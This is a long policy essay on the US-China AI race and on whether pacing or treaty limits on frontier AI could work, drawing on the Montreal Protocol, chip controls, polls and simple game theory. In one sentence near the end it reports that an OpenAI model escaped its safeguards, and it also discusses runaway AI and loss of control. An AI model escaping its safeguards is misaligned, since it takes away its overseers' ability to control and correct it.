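CAISI gave V4 and several American models nine sets of tasks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then treated the models like students who had sat the same exams, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

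chance of solving the task = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and gave the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, at 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so on a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

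On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. DeepSeek acknowledged a longer lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of them use unpublished questions that a developer could not easily have trained on. But outsiders can't easily check those tests either, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. Still, CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to the usual gap. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

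Other estimates make the gap sound small. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

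Both these percentages and the eight-month figure can be right, because the percentages compare scores, and the size of a gap in scores depends on the test. In CAISI's results, V4 got 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On a set of abstract puzzles, V4 got 46% and GPT-5.5 got 79%. The best models now answer nearly all the science questions correctly, so that test can barely show a difference between them.

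In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's test of building web pages. Axios covered the release in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the British and American testing institutes published a comparison of hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

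The gap in hacking ability had still been shrinking. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports the British institute's finding that the leading open-weight models, which were Chinese, trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap may since have stopped shrinking. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

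Most 2026 estimates of the US lead over China fall between four and nine months. They compare publicly available models and provide little information about those that either side is still testing privately.

### Chips and money

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The usual figure for the American advantage in computing power is tenfold. The blogger Scott Alexander uses it in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* and estimates that it gives the United States a lead of one to two years. He cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much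 if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

The United States also leads in spending. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

Alexander's conversion implies that Chinese models should be at least a year behind, but they seem to be closer than that. Chan's explanation is that Chinese developers probably get more out of their chips, smuggle some, rent computers abroad and distil American models. Alexander doubts that they are any more efficient. The lead in models is therefore smaller than the ratio of chips suggests. Chinese developers also depend partly on American progress, because they can only distil models that already exist.

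### Does Beijing want the same thing?

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Alexander describes the strategy as "fast follow", in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in models, spends a decade catching up in chips, and tries to win by putting slightly worse models to work sooner in robots, drones and weapons.

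*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who writes that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI. Beijing's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past export controls, especially in chips, and Chan compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. Chinese companies have also released models, such as Kimi K3, that compete with the best American ones on some kinds of work.

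Beijing's stated aims probably differ from those of American companies, and they could change. A government that wants AI used everywhere has good reasons to want better models too. Aschenbrenner feared what would happen once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", so evidence that it hasn't yet would not reassure him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that talk of a race could bring this about, because China may feel compelled to join a race it believes others are running.

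China's present aims affect which American rules would help it. If its advantage is in putting AI to use, the rules that would help it most are those that burden American users of AI. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination and offer people an appeal. Safety rules for a few frontier developers barely affect those users.

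*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, makes a related objection to Anthropic's May paper. Anthropic assumed that powerful AI would quickly reshape the military balance, but Ding thinks new technology spreads slowly. This is a good point, because an army has to buy equipment and retrain people before a better model helps it much. Ding also mocks predictions of AGI for always being two years away, an objection that has less force after the progress of 2026.

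### What would the rules cost?

Alexander estimated the cost of laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He started with two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, and estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. He added another 1% for rules that safety advocates might want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

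A company with a fixed budget whose costs rise by 2% can afford a training run about 2% smaller. If American developers could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best, the advantage becomes

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8 times

If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and each doubling takes about as long as the last, then a 2% loss is worth less than a hundredth of that, or three to six days.

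The result depends on the cost of a training run. If a run costs $1 billion, $25 million is 2.5% of it, and multiplying by ten for staff and delay, as Alexander did, gives 25%. The advantage would still be eightfold. Alexander concedes that he may be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules might follow. Ten rules costing 10% each would double the cost of training and cut the advantage to fivefold, which would make the China argument a serious one.

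Selling chips to China would do far more damage by the same measure. The Institute for Progress projected that open sales of one advanced Nvidia chip could cut the American advantage in new computing power to about two to one. Alexander points out that some of the loudest critics of safety rules, including David Sacks, have also tried to loosen export controls. People who oppose SB 53 because they fear losing the lead should oppose those sales much more strongly.

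Sacks's side has an answer on chips, which Chan partly supports. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but have also pushed China into building its own chip industry. Chinese-made chips had 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Chan would keep the controls but rely on them less.

Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and requiring chips to report their location would make them harder to smuggle.

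### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's proposed waiting period costs time directly, and a company can't buy the time back with a bigger budget. Eight months is about 243 days. If all American progress stopped during a single wait of 60 to 90 days and China carried on as before, the wait would use up between a quarter and a little over a third of the lead. That is at least ten times the cost of the testing and disclosure rules. But a company would have to wait again for each much stronger model, and its researchers would keep working in the meantime, so a better formula is

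lead left = lead − (number of waits × length of each wait × share of progress lost)

| Assumption | Lead left out of eight months |
|---|---|
| One wait, all progress stops | 5 to 6 months |
| Three waits, all progress stops | Between 2 months ahead and 1 month behind |
| Three waits, half of progress continues | 3½ to 5 months |
| Three waits, and Chinese developers slow down equally | 8 months |

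Nobody has measured how much a wait would slow progress, and that amount matters more than anything else in the table except the number of waits. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by 126 days, which would use up about half of the lead. The assumption in the last row is the most doubtful. Chinese developers who distil American models would slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly. But Amodei's rule would restrict how a company uses a new model in its own research. It would not by itself stop the company from selling the model, and customers could still distil it.

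The result also depends on the size of the initial lead. Epoch AI (2026) finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. If that is the real lead, one 90-day wait during which work stopped completely would leave about a month of it. If the lead is nine months, as Ahmed has it, the same wait would leave six.

The China argument is therefore weak against rules like SB 53 but reasonable against long delays that apply only to American companies. Aschenbrenner would add that a month of lead becomes more valuable once AI speeds up its own development, but Amodei thinks that is also when a slowdown is most needed.

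### What voters think

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same of competing with China. The companies' calls for a slowdown that month probably did not create the opinion that AI is moving too fast, since *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 63% already held it in February.

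Most Americans also don't know that their country is ahead. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% called them equal, and a third were unsure. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead.

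RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) appears to show quite a different result, with 72% of its 2,000 respondents rating American leadership at least 6 out of 10 in importance. Much of the difference comes from the scale, since 6 out of 10 is a lower bar than "very important". RAND also ran its survey in the spring of 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed people.

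People can want both a lead over China and strict AI rules, so polls are more useful when respondents have to choose between them. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Most chose stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier had a similar result, though most of its respondents also wanted to keep the American lead. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, only 16% chose to override state AI laws. The institute campaigns for regulation and wrote the questions, so its figures call for more caution than those from Pew or AP-NORC, neither of which tested the trade-off.

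*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, randomly varying the features of a policy to see which versions people preferred. On average, people favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. The preference for international rules is encouraging for those who want the same limit to apply to everyone, although people may like the idea of a treaty more than the concessions needed to get one.

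An experiment can show whether talk of a race changes people's minds, which polls like these can't. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on a survey of 2,000 American adults, describes such an experiment. Every respondent was told that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article, chosen at random from three. One said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead and quoted a national security official. Another warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third combined that warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to common humanity.

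The article about staying ahead barely changed people's views. The one quoting Musk reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The experiment tested three articles on two questions, so one clear effect among six comparisons may be partly due to chance. The comparison group had also just read about an arms race, so the results can't show how talk of a race affects people compared with no such talk. The experiment also took place years before ChatGPT and covered military spending, not rules for AI companies.

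### What happened to the bills

Legislators and officials may be easier to persuade than voters. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer for its article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an AI race has kept American regulation weak and reduced international agreements to statements of principle. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations".

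The China argument has had less effect on policy than Sacks's remark suggests. The ten-year ban on state AI laws failed despite the argument, preemption did not get into the defence bill, and Trump's order cancelled no state law. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier developers after opponents had made the argument for months.

Recent US policy doesn't clearly show whether the China argument has had an effect. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI had raised China, but he gave a different reason. Congress has passed no binding safety law for frontier models, though it is slow to regulate most new technologies, so its inaction can be explained without China. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws doesn't show that senators rejected the argument, since many had other reasons to oppose the ban.

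Counting votes also leaves out any effect the China argument had before a bill reached a vote. It may have helped turn SB 1047 into the milder SB 53, or discouraged a legislator from proposing licences. Companies also have the most reason to use it against the bills they fear most, which face heavy lobbying anyway, so comparing those bills with others would not isolate its effect. A fair test would need similar bills that differed only in whether opponents brought up China, and no such set exists.

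The three state laws that passed despite the China argument reduce the US lead only slightly, even under pessimistic assumptions. The argument is much stronger against a mandatory delay, but legislators have not yet had to vote on one.

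## When an argument about foreign competitors leads to limits

DuPont asked for a treaty in 1986 because it feared foreign rivals, and OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in 2025 for the same reason. But the two companies stood to gain and lose different things from a limit. Game theory gives a simple way to see which differences matter.

### A game changed one number at a time

Two countries each choose whether to limit an industry or let it continue. The payoffs are invented for illustration. In each cell, the first number is the payoff for the country choosing the row, and the second is its rival's payoff.

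| | Rival limits | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Continue | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country gets 4 by continuing and 3 by limiting if its rival limits, and 1 by continuing and 0 by limiting if its rival continues. Each country does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both limited. The foreign-competitor argument is correct in this game because a country that limits alone gets 0, the worst result.

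Changing the payoffs changes the advice. The table shows what one country gets in each version.

| Version | Both limit | Limit alone | Continue alone | Both continue | Best reply to a rival that limits | Best reply to a rival that continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Continue | Continue |
| Penalty of 2 for continuing alone | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Limit | Continue |
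| Substitute worth 2 to whoever limits | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Limit | Limit |
| Penalty, with a prize of 8 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Continue | Continue |
| Substitute, with a prize of 8 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 | Continue | Limit |
| Danger costing everyone 6, with a prize of 8 | 3 | −6 | 2 | −5 | Limit | Continue |

A trade penalty makes limiting the best reply to limiting, but a country still does better to continue if it expects its rival to. It therefore has to guess. If p is the chance that the rival limits, limiting pays when

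3p > 2p + (1 − p), that is, when p > ½

When a substitute can be sold, a country doesn't have to guess what its rival will do, because limiting is its better choice either way. But neither remedy works if racing alone brings a large enough gain. Even with a substitute on sale, one country then races while the other prefers to limit.

In the last version there is no penalty or substitute, but both countries lose 6 if either continues. A country that continues alone then gets 8 − 6 = 2, less than the 3 it would get from a shared limit. As in the version with a penalty, each country limits only if it trusts the other to do the same.

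### A price for staying outside the treaty

The Montreal Protocol included trade penalties for countries that did not join. Under the original 1987 wording of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They then had to list products containing CFCs and ban imports of those too. They also had to discourage exports of the technology for making or using CFCs. But a non-member that met the treaty's limits and reported its data could keep selling to members.

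Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more countries joined the Montreal Protocol, the market left to non-members shrank until they more or less had to join. Manufacturers also could not escape the rules by moving to a non-member country and selling back to members. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists this among the reasons the ozone problem was easier to solve than it looked.

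Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, call this a tipping situation. They cite the economist Ulrich Wagner, who found that because of the trade ban, early ratifications by some countries caused others to ratify. The ban wasn't the only reason countries joined, since a fund that paid developing countries to switch also drew in members. But the ban helped answer the complaint American producers had made since 1978, that a limit would cause them to lose customers to foreign competitors.

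The penalty is less reliable if the punished country hits back. Suppose a country that continues alone answers the penalty with one of its own, also worth 2, against the country that limits. Limiting alone now brings −2, and limiting pays only when

3p − 2(1 − p) > 2p + (1 − p), that is, when p > ¾

A country must be three-quarters sure that its rival will also limit before limiting is worth the risk. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion for many countries. If outsiders can retaliate, the outcome best for everyone is no longer the safest choice, and countries may not choose it.

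An experiment also tested this with groups of volunteers, who voted on whether to tie trade to a contribution that helped everybody. Groups tried to create the tie more often when a single vote was enough, but they were more likely to cooperate and did better overall when it required a large enough majority. The Montreal Protocol's requirement of 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of consumption served a similar purpose.

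Threats can succeed without anyone carrying them out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the 2002 US steel tariffs. After the World Trade Organization ruled against them, the European Union prepared tariffs on Florida citrus and other politically sensitive goods, to take effect in December 2003, less than a year before a US presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start.

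Barrett is much less hopeful about conditional promises with no threat behind them. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did, and dropped the idea when they refused. At Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15% on similar terms and settled for 8%. European governments seem to have been sincere, but their offers changed almost nothing abroad. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, that leading laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions, was also a conditional promise with no threat behind it.

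### Could chips do the same job?

The closest thing to such a penalty in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which Washington already restricts. A penalty influences a choice only if it depends on that choice. If China loses 2 whether it limits or not, it gets 1 by limiting alongside the United States and 2 by continuing alone, so it continues. Amodei's September plan called for Beijing's cooperation but kept the chip controls whatever Beijing decided. The controls may lengthen the American lead, but on those terms they give China no reason to limit anything. The Montreal ban did give countries a reason to comply, because those that complied were no longer punished.

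Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose making the threat conditional. They argue that China will reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. In the game, the penalty needed depends on the terms of the deal. If being stuck behind makes a shared limit worth only 1 to China instead of 3, a penalty of 2 no longer works, because continuing alone still brings 2 after the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed 3, or the terms would have to be fairer.

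Throttling also invites retaliation. The two countries' trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and a broad threat to trade would probably end it.

A chip threat may also lose force with time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects how much more AI computing power the United States will have than China under two policies:

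| Policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip industry grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent American chips through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls and stop H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese factories do well, strict controls still help, but the advantage falls by more than half in three years. A threat to withhold chips is therefore probably worth more now than it will be in 2030.

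Accounts differ on how much China wants the chips on offer. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. But according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that there was "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips. Beijing may have discouraged the purchases. If so, it has already accepted much of the loss that the threat relies on.

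AI Frontiers suggests a middle course in which Washington would sell China chips tied to the quality of those China makes itself, keeping a fixed US advantage. Such sales could reward compliance with a pacing deal, but China would keep the chips if the deal collapsed.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a deal with almost no penalty. The members of NATO and China would cap the computing power used to train a model. Finke discusses designs in which members could switch off one another's AI data centres, but assumes no such system will exist, so countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. In the original game, a country would keep its promise only if it lost more than 1 in reputation by breaking it. With a prize of 8, the loss would have to be more than 5.

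Even a deal that both sides kept would need a way to end. Finke suggests a fixed period, after which a new international organisation would set the conditions for raising the cap. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest large data centre so far. None of the eight arrangements Finke surveyed, including the ozone agreements and several arms treaties, specified when its limits should end altogether. The cap would slow development without stopping it, because better algorithms and data would keep improving models. That might make the deal easier to sign but less protective.

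Washington and Beijing are still far from agreeing on such limits. At a summit in September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement limits how capable a model may become.

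### What would pay a company to hold back?

The table gives a country the substitute's payoff of 2 even when it limits alone, but DuPont's substitutes would sell in quantity only once a law had restricted CFCs. If the 2 is added only when both sides limit, a shared limit is worth 5, refusing to limit while the other side does is worth 4, and limiting alone is worth 0. A company in that position has good reason to want a treaty but little reason to act without one, which matches DuPont's behaviour in 1986.

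One way an AI company could try to make up for slower frontier work is to sell narrower products, such as a model built only for reading medical scans. But DuPont's replacement refrigerant did the same job as the CFC, whereas a narrow model does only part of what customers pay a general one for. A rival's next general model may also do the narrow job as well. Companies often distil their smaller models from bigger ones, so the narrow business also depends partly on frontier work.

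Safety services are a smaller prospect. A company could test or monitor other developers' models, but competitors would hesitate to let it look inside them. Scott Alexander estimates that two leading testing nonprofits together spend about $20 million a year, while Anthropic took in $4.8 billion in a single quarter. These budgets don't show how large the market could become, and a law requiring tests would enlarge it, but it would have to grow several hundredfold to replace a frontier business.

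AI companies might profit somewhat from slowing down together. If a model remained the best for a year rather than a few months, its maker would have longer to earn back the cost of training it, much as a cap on CFCs raised the price of those still on sale. But the companies would have to agree to slow down, and Leicht pointed out that some people think the president could use antitrust rules to stop them. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and gain nothing.

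Critics most often suspect AI companies of wanting rules that favour large firms. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit a big firm sells and $3 to a small firm's. If the market price rises by $2, the big firm earns $1 more on each unit it still sells.

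The wish to burden rivals explains a company's support for audits and paperwork better than its support for a slowdown, because a company can ask for tests that smaller rivals would struggle to afford and go on training larger models. Testing rules also work poorly against Chinese rivals. An American rule could reach a Chinese company selling in the United States, but regulators can't easily fine the supplier of a free model that a customer has already downloaded. A company that wanted to handicap Chinese developers would gain more from chip controls.

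Maxwell and Briscoe offer a less cynical account of why companies support rules. Industries are rarely united, so regulators and campaigners can ally with the firms that a rule would hurt least, forming what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy". DuPont had practised this kind of politics before 1986. Irving Shapiro, its chairman from 1974, thought that resisting every environmental law was self-defeating. In 1976 he had a senior executive help Congress and the EPA draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, which made companies pay to test new chemicals before selling them. He later called the result "a lot better than it would have been" had the industry simply fought it. In 1980 DuPont broke with the chemical industry's trade association to support a law making companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites.

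AI companies are divided enough for a coalition like this. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and loses if anyone slows down, while a developer that already does the required safety work loses less from a law requiring it. Many campaigners don't trust Anthropic, the most likely partner, as the November statement calling it unsafe showed. Environmental groups didn't trust DuPont either, but they were suing a government that was already pushing the company toward what they wanted.

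Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that a coalition like the one behind the ozone limits would work for climate change. The CFC limits spread small costs across many users, and a few large producers expected big gains. Cutting carbon emissions would impose heavy costs on a few industries and spread the benefits across everyone. Limiting the pace of AI development looks more like climate policy, because a few developers, chipmakers and their investors would bear the costs while everybody else would benefit from greater safety.

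DuPont could also give up CFCs without risking the company, since they brought in about 2% of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all of their revenue from frontier models. Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising, is most like DuPont in this respect. Yet by the end of November 2026 Google DeepMind had offered less than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the size of the sacrifice can't fully explain what companies offer.

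### How large the prize, how large the danger

A country deciding whether to go on alone while its rival limits has to compare

prize − danger with 3

People who expect AI to become enormously powerful tend to see both a bigger prize for leading and a bigger danger. Rhodium Group describes the main dispute as whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. Anthropic and many hawks on China lean towards the first view, and conclude that the United States can slow down only if it also slows China. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, has treated self-improvement as another step in normal development. His view implies a smaller prize, which ought to make a limit easier to accept, but it also implies less danger and so leaves little reason for a limit.

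Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, disputes the size of the prize, arguing that people who expect pacing to let China win misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in long-range missiles, when it was actually behind. The comparison is a useful warning about estimates made by frightened people. But the missile gap was an error about who was ahead, and many supporters of chip controls already think America is ahead and worry about how quickly it could lose its lead.

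A decisive prize would also remove a common route to cooperation. Countries that face the same dilemma repeatedly can hold each other to a bargain, since each can punish cheating next time. Barrett and Dannenberg think trade agreements are easier to keep than climate treaties partly because tariffs apply between pairs of countries, so a country that is cheated can retaliate directly. Only the United States and China lead in AI, so direct punishment ought to be possible, but if the first to cheat wins for good, the other has no later chance to punish it. CFC producers never faced such a prize, since a company that cheated on CFC limits would just have sold more refrigerant.

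Governments can also disagree about the danger. Suppose that losing control of AI would mean a loss of 60 for everyone, and that one government puts the chance at 10%. It expects a loss of 6, as in the table, and would accept a shared limit. A government that puts the chance at 5% expects a loss of 3. Going alone is worth 8 − 3 = 5 to that government, so it continues whatever its rival does. The more worried government then has no partner and continues as well. A shared limit therefore requires each government to put the chance above the break-even point of one in 12, or about 8%, and to think that the other does too.

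In May 2026 Bessent said Trump and Xi needed to address two dangers, weaponization and runaway AI, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Half a year later they had agreed something about weapons, but on runaway AI they had only the incident channel. The game suggests this may be because neither country gains much by letting software start a war without a person deciding, so refusing to rule that out brings little advantage, while building the most capable model may bring a larger one.

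The same article shows how little trust there is. Its author told a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that, after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years to learn to cooperate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets.

The warnings of 2026 are also vague compared with what seems to persuade people in experiments. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid crossing a threshold that would trigger a shared catastrophe. Together with earlier work, the results suggest that uncertainty about the threshold may have to fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value before people act together. Even an early warning did not guarantee that groups would contribute enough to be safe.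 No one can name the level of AI capability at which control would fail, even to within 30%. The Ozone Trends Panel reported a loss that had already happened, whereas Amodei's botnet was a worry about the coming year.

Another assumption in the game divides Amodei from people who want an American pause. In the table, the danger is 6 whether one country continues or two do, so a country that stops alone is no safer. Suppose instead that the danger to everyone is 10 when two careless developers race and still 6 when only one continues. Limiting alone then brings −6 and both continuing brings 1 − 10 = −9, so limiting is the best choice even against a rival that continues. Anyone who thinks that racing itself makes AI much more dangerous therefore has a reason to stop first, while someone who thinks one reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster does not.

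### Producers, domestic rules, inspection and leadership

Having few producers makes bargaining easier in both industries. Maxwell and Briscoe counted fewer than half a dozen major makers of CFCs, and only a handful of American and Chinese companies can train the best AI models. But a holdout matters more in AI. A small country that kept making CFCs added only its own emissions to the atmosphere, whereas Leicht thinks that if one major AI developer ignored an agreement, almost as much risk would remain as with no agreement.

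Countries can reach a treaty even with an adversary. The Soviet Union made CFCs and joined the Montreal Protocol during the Cold War, after negotiators let it complete plants already in its five-year plan. But it was not in a race with the United States over refrigerants, and the concession did little harm to other countries.

The EPA's court deadline helped push DuPont towards a treaty in 1986. In late 2026, AI companies face a real but less immediate threat of domestic rules. No court has ordered a federal agency to limit frontier AI, and the state laws require disclosure. But Rhodium Group reports that the Democrats swept the November midterm elections, a result their leaders presented partly as a rebuke to an overly powerful technology lobby. The Congress that takes office in January may frighten the companies more than the last one did, though Trump could still veto its bills.

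CFC production was much easier to inspect than AI training. DuPont helped develop a reliable system in which producers reported their output, and a CFC factory makes a physical product that inspectors can weigh. Scientists can also detect CFC emissions in the air. In 2018 they noticed from air samples that the world was emitting more CFC-11 than the reported figures could explain, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. An illicit training run leaves no such trace. It needs a large data centre and a great deal of electricity, but outsiders can see the building more easily than they can tell what its chips are doing.

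Governments also led in the 1980s in a way they haven't since. From November 1986 the United States officially wanted cuts of up to 95%, far more than DuPont wanted. It had an unusually good reason, since, as *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes, the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, by enough to support action even by a single influential state. So cutting CFCs was never a true prisoner's dilemma for the United States as a country, though it was for American producers, who would lose sales if they alone faced the rules.

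No government has a comparable calculation for AI. Trump rejected pacing, and China's foreign ministry dismissed it. Britain has called for a global pact, but its only frontier AI company, Google DeepMind, is American-owned.

| Condition | CFCs, 1986 to 1988 | Frontier AI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for outsiders | Import bans agreed in 1987, avoidable by complying | Chip controls that apply whatever China does |
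| Pay for restraint | Expected sales of dearer substitutes, once the law limited CFCs | Nothing of similar size |
| Prize for going alone | Extra sales of a cheap commodity | Disputed, perhaps military dominance |
| Shared danger | Ozone loss, measured over the northern hemisphere by March 1988 | Alarming incidents and forecasts that disagree |
| Major producers | Fewer than six, mostly in allied countries | A handful, in two rival countries |
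| Threat of domestic rules | Strong in 1986, weaker by early 1988 | Growing, but subject to a veto |
| Checking compliance | Production reports and air samples | Methods still in development |
| Government leadership | The United States, ahead of its industry | Britain; the United States and China decline |

### 1986, 1988 or neither?

One reason to compare the present with 1986 is that DuPont wanted one cap for every producer, and Amodei wants one speed limit for every American developer. Both asked after concluding that growth at the existing rate was dangerous. Neither company had a replacement ready to sell, and both faced suspicion from competitors. Falkner writes that DuPont's 1986 statement single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front. Anthropic's essay in September had a similar effect on the AI companies' united preference for voluntary rules, and within nine hours three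 rivals had agreed with it in principle.

Supporters of this comparison can also argue that the lack of a binding AI treaty in December 2026 proves little, because in September 1986 a binding treaty on CFCs was still a year away and looked unlikely to be strict.

DuPont and some AI companies have made sacrifices that no law required. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs nine days after the ozone report. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one escaped its safeguards, and Anthropic put off its next training run by at least six weeks. In each case the company's technical staff had seen the evidence first-hand. The scale was very different, though, because DuPont planned to give up a product permanently, with a treaty about to bind its rivals, while Anthropic only postponed a product.

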